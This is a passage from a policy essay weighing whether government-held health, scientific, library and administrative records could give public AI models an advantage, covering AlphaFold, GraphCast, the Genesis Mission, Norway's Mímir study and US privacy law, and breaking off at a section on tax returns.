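Foresight, Delphi-2M and Epic's models could not have shown a general advantage. They predict medical events and have no words in their vocabularies, so they cannot write sentences or computer programs. Comet uses the design of Qwen2, a Chinese language model, but none of its trained weights. Any general advantage would have to come from putting the records, or what a model has learned from them, into a general language model.

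Researchers are now connecting the two kinds of model. Clin-JEPA trains together a language model that summarises hourly hospital records and a second model that predicts how the summary will change. According to *Medical world models in healthcare*, its developers report that its forecasts deteriorate less over 48 hours than those of systems that train the two parts separately. *InterGenEHR+* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) lets users steer the generation of patient timelines with plain-language instructions. Both projects aim to improve medical forecasts or simulations, and neither tests general ability.

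A general model could instead read the records directly, but it performs worse with large numbers of patients. Charts are long and repetitive, and a question about a population may involve thousands of them. *The Verbose Context Problem in Medical Records* (2026) tested compressing the records and splitting the work between AI agents, but neither prevented the decline. An event model handles the same records compactly, so a language model could use it as a tool, like a calculator. A hospital would then get better forecasts, but the language model itself would be no more capable.

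The published evidence therefore supports an advantage in health tasks at most. Private developers without health records would struggle to match it, but Epic already has such records, and Microsoft's researchers have helped build models with them. A state's best chance of beating Epic is in long-term forecasts that depend on complete records of births, deaths and life outside hospital. No public project has yet published results from a model trained on all of these.

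Reinforcement learning on health records might also improve a model's abilities outside medicine. *Reinforcement Learning over Patient Trajectories for Clinical Reasoning in EHR Foundation Models* (2026) applies the method to clinical reasoning. A general language model could practise forecasting on patients' records, much as it might on old intelligence files. With millions of patients, it might learn to weigh incomplete evidence and avoid overconfidence, which would help in many other fields. No published experiment seems to have tested whether such skills carry over to those fields. A health service would also need to show that a model learns something about judgement from patients' histories that it does not learn from old news.

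## What would scientific archives add?

Health and intelligence records have not yet given any public project a proven lead. Publicly funded scientific archives have a better record, having twice helped AI models overtake the best earlier methods in a field, first in predicting protein shapes and then in forecasting the weather. Both archives were open, and private companies were among the first to use them.

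### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years. Since 1971 researchers have deposited their results in the Protein Data Bank, which public bodies in several countries fund. Journals generally refuse to publish a new structure until researchers have deposited it, so the archive is unusually complete, and all of it follows a standard format.

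DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, its 2020 model, on about 170,000 of these structures. The uncompressed files total around 200 gigabytes, about a three-hundredth of the size of the first Apertus model's training text. To predict a shape, the program first looks up related proteins from other species in public genetic databases. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one must compensate for a change in the other. A neural network turns these clues into three-dimensional coordinates, and training pushes those coordinates towards the measured ones. DeepMind also had the model predict the structures of about 350,000 unmeasured proteins and trained it further on the predictions with the highest confidence scores.

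Every two years, the organisers of a contest called CASP ask researchers to predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020, AlphaFold's median error along the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

*Science* (Kratsios, 2026), a report to the US president from the head of the White House science office, uses protein structure as a model of a problem that suits AI. Proteins have a vast number of possible shapes, decades of experiments had provided training data, and the CASP prediction contest measured progress. Few archives have all three of these advantages.

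University researchers soon caught up, because they had the same data. In 2021 a group at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold's accuracy, and an academic project called OpenFold later matched AlphaFold. Its developers found that training on about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the training set, was enough to reach most of that accuracy. In May 2024 DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3, which also handles DNA and drug molecules, and restricted it to non-commercial use. Six months later, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, a model of similar accuracy that anyone could use.

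Exclusive control of the Protein Data Bank would have been valuable to a government. At the commonly quoted cost of $100,000 per structure, a competitor would have needed about $17 billion to rebuild AlphaFold's training set. But laboratories all over the world filled the archive partly because they could all use it, so a closed version would have been much smaller.

### Weather forecasts

ERA5 is a reconstruction of past weather by the European weather centre, ECMWF. It combines old measurements from balloons, ships and satellites with ECMWF's physics-based forecasting model. The model filled the gaps between measurements, producing a complete global grid of temperature, wind and humidity.

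GraphCast, which DeepMind published in 2023, was trained on 39 years of this archive. Each snapshot of the atmosphere contains about 236 million numbers, so four snapshots a day for 39 years come to about 54 terabytes at four bytes per number. GraphCast takes two snapshots six hours apart and predicts the next one. Repeating this 40 times, with its own predictions as input, produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip. GraphCast beat ECMWF's main physics-based forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. The Chinese company Huawei had similar success with the same archive, and Nvidia had published a model in 2022.

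ECMWF then built its own AI model, AIFS, and put it into daily operation in February 2025. It was up to 20 per cent more accurate than the centre's physics-based model on some measures. A second version, which produces a range of possible forecasts, followed in July. Google's GenCast, which also produces a range, had already beaten the centre's physics-based equivalent on 97 per cent of 1,320 measures. These headline results compare each AI model with a physics-based one, so they don't show whether Google or ECMWF is ahead.

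Open training data gave the public centre no head start, but the companies still depend on public forecasters. Most AI forecasts start from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, which weather centres calculate from the day's observations.

Both leads were domain advantages, since neither AlphaFold nor GraphCast can do anything outside its own field.

### The Genesis Mission's first year

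The Genesis Mission is the nearest thing to a real test because it is deliberately trying to produce AI models from federal science, whereas nobody planned the Protein Data Bank or ERA5 to win a contest in AI. The White House order of November 2025 made the Energy Secretary responsible for a platform that would join supercomputers, AI models, robotic laboratories and datasets.

The order gave the secretary 120 days, until 24 March 2026, to choose the first data and models. That task included digitising and standardising the data, describing it and tracking its origins. By the same date, the secretary had to plan how to bring in datasets from other agencies, universities and approved companies. Within 270 days, by 21 August, the department had to try to demonstrate a working platform on at least one scientific challenge. An executive order cannot provide money, so this one made the demonstration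 depend on what Congress had appropriated.

The first $320 million, reported that December in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025), went largely to national laboratories. Most of the early funding came from the department's ordinary budget, including money for research it already supported, according to the Institute for Progress' *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*. The 2025 budget law added $150 million for civilian work and $115 million for the nuclear weapons agency.

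Funding commitments to the Genesis Mission grew quickly in July 2026. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) counted that sum across more than 15 agencies, and the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million from outside partners. Kratsios puts American companies' commitments to AI infrastructure in 2025 alone at more than $400 billion, about 80 times the federal figure. A year into the mission, its director, Darío Gil, was still asking Congress for more money (Wilkinson (2026), *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). He has especially stressed the government's shortage of AI supercomputers, as Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 million bet to supercharge science faces spending headwinds* reports. He also disputes reports that the department is taking money from other research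 to pay for Genesis (Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

By October the Genesis Mission had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Researchers had submitted more than 5,000 proposals (EconoTimes, *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects*, 2026). *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), the department's summary of the year, lists mobilised scientists, billions in partnerships and a foundation for later discoveries. These are mostly inputs, so they cannot show whether federal data has made any model better than its private rivals.

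The latest awards, $159 million for 12 projects, give a better idea of what the data might make possible. A team led by the University of California San Diego plans to expand the database of RNA structures fivefold and train models on it. RNA is a chain molecule like protein, but with far fewer known structures, so this is close to an attempt to repeat AlphaFold's success. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, leads a project to build a simulated twin of its experimental fusion machine. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory leads another, to build software that designs and runs particle accelerators. Success in any of these projects would give a domain advantage.

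Kratsios doesn't expect the government to overtake the leading AI companies. The report says frontier capabilities are concentrated in private laboratories, and that public institutions should learn to use them rather than duplicate them. It calls for federal money to steer AI towards problems whose solution would open up whole branches of research.

### Genesis-Science-1

One Genesis project aims to build a broad language model. In July 2026 the department and Arcee AI, a San Francisco company, announced Genesis-Science-1, a model with about a trillion weights for scientific research. Arcee will build it on the next generation of its Trinity models and release the weights for anyone to download (Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026)).

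Arcee finds the computing power, prepares the training data and does the pretraining and post-training. The national laboratories supply material, choose representative research tasks, design the tests and judge the results. Their material may include measurements from instruments, output and logs from supercomputer runs, collections of chemical data and research software. All of it must first pass the department's release review (Arcee AI, *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research*, 2026). The model will therefore show how valuable releasable records are, but little about the value of secret weapons data.

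The unusual part is a set of training environments that Arcee calls workbenches. Each reconstructs a piece of real research, including its code, data, tools, documentation, logs, partial results and failures. The first ones cover modernising old supercomputer code, analysing experiments, running simulations, materials science and energy systems.

An invented example shows how a workbench differs from an exam question. A scientist left behind a simulation of a battery material, written in Fortran in the 1990s. The simulation crashed two-thirds of the way through. Two log files give different final energies, and there is a note that an earlier run "looked wrong". The model has to find out why the program crashed, decide which log to trust, restart from the last good point and write a report. Some of this is easy to score automatically, such as whether the repaired program runs and whether energy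 stays constant where physics requires it. But a scientist has to judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence.

Arcee sets a similar standard for the real model. In a successful run, the model must go from a plan to a report, change course when the evidence changes, recover when tools fail and leave a record that another researcher can check. People will approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of resources.

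Universities, companies and other organisations can also contribute material, while keeping ownership and setting the terms of use. A proposal must pass five checks, covering scientific fit, rights, readiness, technical integration and final selection. In the first round, the Department of Energy (2026) gave applicants offering text and code for the early training stages until 14 August to apply and, if selected, until 28 August to deliver. Two weeks is enough to send files that are already in order, but not to clean up a neglected archive. The Department of Energy (2026) expects further rounds every three months.

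Arcee promised to release the model before the end of 2026. By early December, neither it nor any test scores had appeared, so the model can't yet be compared with the frontier models.

Arcee's earlier work gives some idea of where the new model will start. Trinity Large has 400 billion weights and uses 13 billion of them for each token. The company built its whole 2025 range for about $20 million, including salaries, and its chief executive describes the goal as catching up with Chinese open models (Dina (2026), in *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*). The Decoder reports that a version of Trinity Large trained to reason kept up with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on tasks for AI agents but lagged in general reasoning. Anthropic has since replaced Opus 4.6 with stronger models.

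The new model will be larger and may start from a much better base. Even so, the laboratories' material will probably have to help it catch up with private models before it can pull ahead. MedGemma did that with retina photographs, where general models were weak. But much of Genesis-Science-1's work will be programming and data analysis, and private developers have spent years and a great deal of money improving their models at both.

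### What curation involves

Kratsios says that much of America's most valuable scientific data is inaccessible, uncurated or under restrictive licences. The report gives no percentage, and a meaningful one would be hard to produce because nobody has a full list of what the laboratories and their researchers keep. Volume figures such as Thompson's 14,000-fold comparison with GPT-5's training data don't account for these obstacles.

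Suppose an X-ray facility has a file from 2009 containing ten million numbers. Before a model can learn about materials from it, someone has to establish which sample was in the beam, how strong the beam was and what units the detector used, then convert the file from the instrument maker's format into a common one. A curator then removes or marks faulty readings, links the file to the calibration run from the same day, and checks that the department has the right to release it. If the only person who knew the detector was faulty that March has retired, the faulty readings stay in the file unmarked.

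The department's consortium for building scientific models has set out three levels of documentation, in the Department of Energy's *What is ModCon?* (2026).

| Document | What it contains | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Standard fields that let software find and manage the data | Software can do much of it |
| Data card | Background, file layout, methods and rules for reuse | People or software |
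| Datasheet | How researchers made the data, what it is for, its limits, and knowledge they usually pass on by word of mouth | People, perhaps starting from an automatic draft |

Under the consortium's working definition, data is "AI-ready" if a program can load it into a model and it comes with some extra description. A dataset can meet that standard and still be wrong or useless. By April 2026 researchers could search eight catalogues, containing petabytes of data, through a single entry point, but the consortium was still testing tools to assess how ready the data was.

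AI can take over some of the work. The consortium is developing software that lets an AI agent turn raw data into a usable form. Scientists can run it with commercial agents such as Claude or Codex, so the public project is already using private models to prepare the data that might give it an edge. Agents can quickly convert units and spot impossible values, but they cannot recover information that was never recorded.

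Human time is therefore likely to be the main cost. NASA alone has 18,755 collections of Earth observations. If we guess that a proper datasheet takes an expert three working days, writing one for every collection would take about 250 person-years. The consortium reserves datasheets for published, elite datasets, which makes the task manageable but leaves most of the archive with less detailed descriptions.

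FedScoop reports that the department's first $320 million was meant partly to start curating decades of laboratory data. That sum also covers a shared computing platform and model development, so it doesn't show what curation alone would cost. The Data Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for better public data, points out that curation never quite ends, because instruments change, formats go out of date and new results arrive. In its latest survey, most chief data officers in federal agencies had five or fewer staff.

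Researchers may underestimate the problem at first. When the consortium asked its model-building teams which tasks they most wanted AI to speed up, extracting and cleaning data ranked twelfth of 13. The organisers expect such tasks to matter more as the teams gain experience.

### Records of failure

The best argument that scientific archives could give a wider edge rests more on their record of how research happens than on its findings. Published papers describe successful work in a tidy order. They rarely mention abandoned approaches, broken equipment or a week spent on a software bug, so even training on every paper would expose a model to very little of this.

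Leaving out failures can also teach a model something false. Suppose a laboratory tries to make a new ceramic 100 times, 80 times in a hot furnace and 20 times in a cooler one. One attempt in ten works at either temperature, so the laboratory publishes eight hot recipes and two cool ones. A model trained only on the papers gets four times as many hot recipes as cool ones and may predict that heat helps. The laboratory's notebooks would show that temperature made no difference.

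Published results are often unreliable as well. Kratsios cites findings that between half and two-thirds of psychology studies failed when other researchers repeated them. Raw data and complete records could help a model learn which kinds of evidence tend to be reliable, which would be useful far beyond the laboratory that kept the records.

But the state may not have these records. Kratsios says that researchers routinely abandon data from failed trials, either because nobody pays to store and organise it or because they see no demand for it. Information about laboratory procedures is scattered. The records of failure most likely to survive are those that computers made automatically, such as error logs and data from crashed simulations. These records suit Genesis-Science-1, whose workbenches rely heavily on computing, but they omit much of what goes wrong at a laboratory bench.

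Private developers also have records of failure. A leading AI company keeps the code, logs and results from large numbers of experiments on its own models, and many of those experiments fail. A model could probably learn planning, debugging and how to judge evidence from those files about as well as from a supercomputer log. The laboratories' advantage is variety. They cover physics, chemistry, biology and engineering, and a model might learn more general habits from several fields than from one.

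### Instruments that can check predictions

National laboratories could offer both old records and instruments that can test a model's new ideas. In the physical sciences, experiments often play the role that proof checkers play in mathematics.

A-Lab, a robotic facility at Lawrence Berkeley, makes new inorganic materials. Polybot, a modular robot system at Argonne National Laboratory, measures the properties of materials. A model connected to such a facility could propose a material, have the robots make and measure it, and learn from the result even if the attempt failed. Failures would enter the training data in a consistent format, along with the experimental conditions, so nobody would have to reconstruct them 20 years later.

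Kratsios suggests that such loops could cut the time from discovering a material to using it, now around 20 years, by a factor of ten, though this is more a hope than a measurement. According to the report, scientists trying to automate their work can spend months getting instruments from different makers to communicate.

The time experiments take also limits how fast a model can learn this way. A facility that ran 20 experiments a day would produce 7,300 results a year, while a computer can check far more short programs than that in an hour. Each experimental result would need to be very useful for training, and most of what a model learned would concern the materials tested. Experiments would therefore strengthen an advantage in one field more reliably than a general one.

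The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories employ about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff, and have particle accelerators and powerful X-ray sources that no AI company is likely to build. Companies can more easily acquire ordinary laboratory robots, and start-ups such as Periodic Labs are building automated laboratories partly to produce training data that the web lacks, including negative results. Some of the national laboratories' AI partners may also be able to work directly with the laboratories' instruments.

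### Progress without the archives

Private AI models already do serious science without government archives, and the clearest evidence comes from mathematics. In early 2024 a group began translating a proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out, into a form that a computer could check. After 18 months and contributions from more than 20 people, the project was stuck on part of the analysis. In September 2025 a start-up's AI finished the job in three weeks, with 1,100 verified theorems and definitions, according to Kratsios. AI systems also prove new theorems. This work requires published mathematics, computing power and a reliable checker, none of which is exclusive to any government.

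Private models have also become useful in laboratories. Kratsios writes that AI agents can now analyse experimental data and operate equipment without human intervention. These agents learned most of the necessary skills, such as programming and reading technical documents, from sources open to any developer with enough money.

Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because it requires little beyond thinking and checking. Kratsios gives particle physics as the opposite extreme. Physicists have many theories and too little experimental data to choose between them, and a more capable model cannot supply the missing observations. Materials science and biology fall in between. The more a field depends on unpublished measurements, the more an archive or an accelerator should add to a good general model.

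So far, the only argument that scientific records would improve a model's general abilities is an analogy with computer code. Arcee could test this directly by publishing scores for Genesis-Science-1 and its Trinity base on tasks unrelated to science, such as reviewing a contract. Because universities and companies can also contribute data, Arcee would need to test a version trained without the national laboratories' material before crediting them with any improvement.

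## What would national libraries and public records add?

Scientific archives consist largely of measurements, which need a lot of preparation before a language model can learn from them. Books, newspapers and official guidance are much closer to the text that models already train on. Norway has run the most direct test of how much a national library's collection helps a language model, because its government was considering whether to compensate authors and publishers.

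### Norway's Mímir experiment

Many countries have a legal deposit law, which requires publishers to give the national library a copy of what they publish. With the help of such a law, Norway's National Library has digitised almost all books in Norwegian and about 85 per cent of the country's newspapers. In the Mímir project, the library and two universities trained matched models with and without the copyrighted part of this collection. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

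The base training set had 40 billion words, including web pages, Wikipedia, government reports, computer code and books in the public domain. The extended set had 82 billion. It added 27 billion words of copyrighted books and newspapers, and about 15 billion words of other text, mostly web pages and code, to keep the balance of languages the same. Any gain from the extended set could therefore come partly from the other text.

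The team trained a model with 7 billion weights from scratch on each set, using about 256 billion tokens per model. They repeated the comparison starting from Mistral 7B, a finished model trained mainly on English. They also post-trained all four models on nearly 5,000 example instructions. The tests covered 28 tasks grouped into nine skills, each scored out of 100, for a maximum total of 900.

| Starting point | Without copyrighted text | With copyrighted text | Gain |
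|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 414.0 | 441.8 | 6.7% |
| Random weights, plus instructions | 445.4 | 458.4 | 2.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 480.3 | 483.0 | 0.6% |
| Mistral 7B, plus instructions | 503.4 | 503.9 | 0.1% |

The copyrighted text clearly helped a model trained from scratch. It made almost no difference to one that started from Mistral, and the researchers had not tested whether the small gain was statistically significant. They suggest that extra data brings diminishing returns, or that Mistral's undisclosed training data already included similar text. The 5,000 instructions raised the weakest model's score by more than the 27 billion words did. Mistral 7B with no extra Norwegian training scored 448.0, slightly above the model trained from scratch on the whole extended set.

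Among the models that started from random weights, three skills account for about nine-tenths of the gain. Command of Norwegian rose from 38.3 to 47.6, summarising from 32.5 to 41.0, and judging whether a review is positive or negative from 69.5 to 77.1. World knowledge rose by only 2.3 points. Translation and the combined score for fairness and truthfulness both got slightly worse.

De la Rosa and colleagues trained the base model further on one kind of text at a time. Newspapers raised its total score by 6.4 per cent and non-fiction books by 3.2 per cent, while fiction lowered it by 1.4 per cent and translated books by about 1 per cent. The team did not give any model the same amount of further training on the base text, so the extra training itself may explain part of the gains. The tests also measured little of what novels might teach. Fiction made the model's own writing more varied,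 and the team wants new tests of creative writing and understanding of plot.

Mistral's scores also show some forgetting. Further training on the base set raised its summarising score from 10.1 to 35.9 but lowered its world knowledge score from 58.9 to 53.3. The latter was 51.5 when the training set included the copyrighted text. These models are small and old by current standards, and a frontier model that already writes good Norwegian would probably gain less.

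### What models know from British government pages

The British government publishes much of its text for anyone to use. In *Methods to Assess the UK Government's Current Role as a Data Provider*, Majithia and Simperl (2024) of the Open Data Institute in London studied how much language models depend on this text. Ideally, they would have retrained models without it, but developers keep their training data secret and retraining is expensive, so the researchers used a cheaper method called unlearning.

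Unlearning is training in reverse. The program raised the loss on about 20 government pages about welfare, while trying to keep the model's behaviour on other text the same:

L_after(government pages) > L_before(government pages)

L_after(other text) ≈ L_before(other text)

Majithia and Simperl did this to five small models with 2 to 8 billion weights. They asked each model 18 questions that a citizen might ask, before and after unlearning, and marked the answers by hand. Factual errors and omissions rose by 42.6 per cent on average, while the models' grammar and formatting hardly changed. Before unlearning, for example, one version of Llama 3.1 correctly explained how Child Benefit interacts with other payments, but afterwards it got this wrong.

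The damage from unlearning depended on the subject. Answers about mental health support for military reservists barely changed, but answers about how Universal Credit and Child Benefit interact became much worse. Majithia and Simperl counted how many of the first ten non-government search results could answer each question, and found that unlearning did less harm when more of them could.

Unlearning can show that a model knows what is on a page, but not that the model learned it there. If a charity's website explains the same rule in similar words, raising the loss on the government's page will probably also damage what the model learned from the charity. A model trained without the page could still have learned the rule from the charity, so the method may overstate the page's importance. The only control question was about welfare in the United States, which is too remote to reveal damage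 to knowledge of other British subjects.

In another experiment, the researchers asked models for figures from five datasets on the government's open data site, data.gov.uk, such as the number of injuries to railway workers in a given year. The models failed in almost all of 195 attempts. These failures do not establish Majithia and Simperl's conclusion that the site is not a source of training data for AI, because the smaller models also did badly on two widely reported figures, the Bank of England's interest rate and the UK's population. A correct answer is decent evidence that a figure was in the training data, but a wrong answer may only mean that the model saw the number once and did not retain it.

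All of this material is public, so it couldn't give the government an edge. But the link with search results is some reason to think closed files could. If official text matters most on subjects few other people have written about, unpublished text on those subjects could matter even more.

### How many tokens are in a national library?

Harvard's library offers a good basis for an estimate, because it has released the text of nearly a million scanned books. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional Books 1.0*, count 983,004 volumes and 242 billion tokens, or about 246,000 tokens per volume. At their rough rate of 1.25 tokens per word, that is about 197,000 words. If the Library of Congress's 25.77 million catalogued books were all as long as Harvard's, they would contain:

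25.77 million books × 197,000 words × 1.25 tokens per word ≈ 6.3 trillion tokens

The Norwegian data gives a much lower figure. Mímir's copyrighted books average only about 37,000 words each after cleaning and the removal of duplicates.

| Average length taken from | Words per book | Tokens in 25.77 million books | Share of Llama 4 Behemoth's 30 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 197,000 | 6.3 trillion | 21% |
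| Norway | 37,000 | 1.2 trillion | 4% |

The true figure is probably between the two. Even the higher one would lower a frontier model's average loss only slightly, and private developers already have many of the same books. For example, Google scanned Harvard's collection, and Harvard had to download its own copies from Google's servers.

Books may be more useful for their length. More than 629,000 of the Harvard volumes have over 100,000 tokens each, and models tend to struggle with very long texts. *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of K2-V2, an open reasoning model, used the collection as a source of long documents. Learning to follow an argument across 400 pages might also help a model with long reports and large programs. But anyone can use public-domain books to teach a model this skill.

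### Old books, bad scans and copyright

The books a library can freely share are mainly its oldest. At least 60 per cent of Harvard's collection dates from between 1820 and 1920. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford compared a model trained only on text from before 1931 with an otherwise identical one trained on modern web pages. The model trained on older text was weaker on average. Removing questions about things nobody knew in 1930 roughly halved the gap in knowledge, but the web-trained model was still ahead.

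Scanning errors probably explain some of the rest. Software that converts page images to text misreads faded letters, runs page headers into sentences, and garbles tables and sheet music. AI Beat (2026) reports that the talkie team estimated raw scanned text had only about 30 per cent of the learning efficiency of text transcribed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 per cent, according to Gadget Review's *Talkie Is a Vintage LLM AI Time Machine*. On those figures, 6.3 trillion scanned tokens would be equivalent to about 1.9 trillion transcribed tokens before cleaning and 4.4 trillion after. Rereading the same images with better software could reduce the loss further.

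Most libraries also have far more paper than scans. Sweden's national library has digitised only 3 to 4 per cent of its holdings, according to Kungliga biblioteket's *Analys och förberedelse för en bredare användning av Kungl. bibliotekets språkmodeller*. Swedish law adds to the backlog because publishers have to hand over only the printed copy when a work comes out both in print and digitally, so the library scans newspapers that already exist as digital files.

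Legal deposit gives a library a copy of a work, but not necessarily the right to train a model on it and publish the model. The Swedish report cites French guidance from April 2026, which lets a library use deposited works for research on text and data only on its own premises. Legal experts who advised the Swedish library think it can develop models for research under existing law.

Norway's National Library pays newspaper publishers 45 million kroner a year for the right to train on articles at least a year old. The agreement excludes photographs and magazines and does not cover models built to deliver news (Kopinor (2026)), and individual newspapers can opt out. Talks with book publishers had not produced a deal when the Swedish library described them in 2026.

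In August 2026, the National Library of Norway launched new models in its Borealis series, trained partly on these newspapers. Sigma2's *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026) says that they cannot match the largest international models in size, but argues that a model refined for one field can outperform a far larger one in that field. The library also lets companies use the models, with only a few restrictions, such as a ban on deliberately recreating the training texts. The newspapers may therefore help private developers of Norwegian services as much as the state.

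### Recordings of parliament

A Swedish speech model shows a clearer gain from public records. Kungliga biblioteket trained KB-Whisper, which turns speech into text, on more than 50,000 hours of Swedish with matching transcripts. About 40 per cent came from parliamentary debates, for which the state had both the recordings and the official record of what members said. The largest version made half as many word errors in Swedish as a comparable international model. Smaller versions that run on an ordinary laptop matched or beat the best large international models.

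The transcripts made this possible by giving the training program a correct answer for each recording. The library estimates that it has hundreds of thousands of hours of audio and video without any text, and probably more than a million. The advantage is limited to transcribing Swedish, and a company could copy much of it because parliament publishes its debates as open data.

### Tax, census and benefits files

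Tables of personal facts are much less useful to a language model. Suppose a tax file lists a 43-year-old nurse in Leeds with two children and an income of £38,000. A model that sees enough such rows will learn what nurses of that age usually earn. After that, each new row mostly adds how one person differs from the average, which nobody can predict from other people's rows. A model could memorise these differences, but that would breach people's privacy without making the model better at reasoning.

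Once a sample is large, more records add little information about common patterns. The typical error in an average is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation among individuals and n is the number of people sampled. If incomes have a standard deviation of £30,000, a random sample of a million people gives the average to within about £30, and 100 million people give it to within about £3. That extra precision would help a model answer very few questions. Complete records matter more for small groups. A 1 per cent sample would include only about four of a town's 400 care workers, far too few to say much about their pay.

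Economists and tax inspectors can make good use of such detail where confidentiality law allows. Regular payroll returns could show job losses in one industry before a survey does, which would help with economic forecasts. A program can look for fraud by comparing what an employer reports with what the worker declares, and by learning from past audits which mismatches were fraudulent. But inspectors mostly audit returns that already look suspicious, so their results reveal little about fraud in returns that look ordinary. A tax authority that also audited some returns at random would have better training data. A fairly small statistical model could handle most of these tasks.

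Benefits files are more promising for a language model if they include caseworkers' notes and appeal decisions, which show how officials apply overlapping rules to real families. The models in the British experiment depended on government pages most for subjects of this kind. An assistant trained on such files might give much better advice about benefits.

The best-known model trained on population registers is Denmark's *life2vec*. Like the health-record models, it learns from sequences of events, but these include new jobs, pay rises and moves as well as diagnoses. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) describes training it on events from national registers for 2008 to 2015. The model learns to fill in hidden events from the rest and to recognise whether events are in the right order. Its developers then used it to predict early death and aspects of personality.

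*ASCENDgpt* (2025) reports that the registers covered more than 6 million people and that the model scored 0.41 at predicting early death. The score is a form of correlation between predictions and outcomes, where guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. The model found a real pattern but was often wrong about individuals. Life outcomes were also hard to predict in an earlier contest, the Fragile Families Challenge, even with sophisticated methods.

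Later work suggests that a state may not need its whole population's records for this. *LifeSentence* (2026) applies language models to life histories from long-running surveys of about 65,000 people and reports better results than traditional methods across 18 tasks. Users can ask it in plain language for all the events likely to happen before someone retires. If a general language model can make up for having so few life histories, a private developer with a good survey could get some of the value of a national register.

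## What does United States law allow?

Denmark's life2vec model was trained on health, job and income records together. In the United States, separate agencies hold those records under separate secrecy laws, and no general privacy statute covers them all. A project allowed to train on one kind of record may therefore have no right to use another.

| Records | Main law | Heaviest criminal penalty |
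|---|---|---|
| Most federal files on individuals | Privacy Act of 1974 | $5,000 fine |
| Patient records | HIPAA | 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine |
| Tax returns | 26 U.S.C. 6103 | 5 years in prison |
| Census answers | Title 13 | 5 years in prison |
| Other confidential statistics | CIPSEA | 5 years in prison |

These penalties fall on individuals, mostly for knowing or wilful breaches, and HIPAA's maximum penalty applies only to people who act for profit or personal gain, or out of malice. An official who wrongly approves a training run could lose their career, while one who refuses risks very little. This probably makes agencies more cautious than the statutes require.

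### Federal files on individuals

*The Privacy Act of 1974* (U.S. Congress, 1974) protects citizens and permanent residents. It applies to records that an agency retrieves by name or an identifier such as a Social Security number. The agency may not disclose a record without the person's written consent unless an exception applies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Privacy Act of 1974* lists twelve exceptions.

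Several exceptions could help a training project. An agency's own staff may use records they need for their duties, so an agency can train a model on its own files for its own work. It may also give a recipient records that identify nobody, if the recipient promises in writing to use them only for statistics. The most flexible exception is for a "routine use", meaning one compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. The agency must publish each routine use in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and give the public 30 days to comment.

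The word "compatible" is open to interpretation. In *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989), a federal appeals court required a concrete relationship between the purpose of collecting a record and the purpose of disclosing it, and did not consider usefulness to the recipient enough. A department that holds student loan files might justify using them to train a model that spots borrowers in difficulty, but it would struggle to justify using them to train a national chatbot.

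Separate rules cover computer matching, in which agencies compare two sets of records to check who qualifies for a federal benefit or owes money back. The agencies must sign a written agreement, initially for up to 18 months, and must verify a match before they cut anyone's payments. Research projects are exempt if nobody may use the matched data to make decisions about particular people. The exemption covers only the matching rules, so the agency that hands over the file still needs one of the twelve exceptions.

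People who sue over a wrongful disclosure can collect at least $1,000, but only if they show that the agency acted intentionally or willfully and that they lost money as a result.

### Patient records

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) applies to health care providers, insurers and the firms that handle patient data for them. It covers the Department of Veterans Affairs because the department runs hospitals. *More Data Please!* (2020), an article by Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that advises health companies, describes two ways to de-identify records so that HIPAA no longer applies to them. Under "Safe Harbor", the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier and must not know of any way to identify a patient from what remains. Under "Expert Determination", a statistician certifies that the risk of identification is very small. The hospital may then sell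 the data to an AI developer.

Free text makes both routes difficult. A nurse's note might read "son Daniel drives her in from Tulsa", and under Safe Harbor both the son's name and the town must be removed. Software and people both miss some of these details. Safe Harbor also reduces dates to the year, which damages the timelines that event models such as Epic's learn from.

A limited data set keeps dates and towns but drops names and other direct identifiers. The recipient signs a data use agreement and may use the data only for research, public health or health care operations. A project that needs fully identifiable records for research must get each patient's authorisation or a waiver from an ethics or privacy board. The board can grant a waiver only if it finds that the privacy risk is minimal and that the research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver.

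The model's purpose determines which rules apply. If a veterans' hospital trains a model mainly to reduce its own readmissions, the work arguably counts as health care operations and needs no waiver. If the main aim is to produce knowledge that others can use, the work is research. A general-purpose chatbot fits neither description well. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) advises that organisations cannot rely on identifiable patient data to train a general-purpose model, even if they obtained the data lawfully for treatment or billing. Morgan Lewis' *Feeding the Machine* (2026) adds that masked data may still count as identifiable if it does not meet HIPAA's de-identification standard.

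### Tax returns

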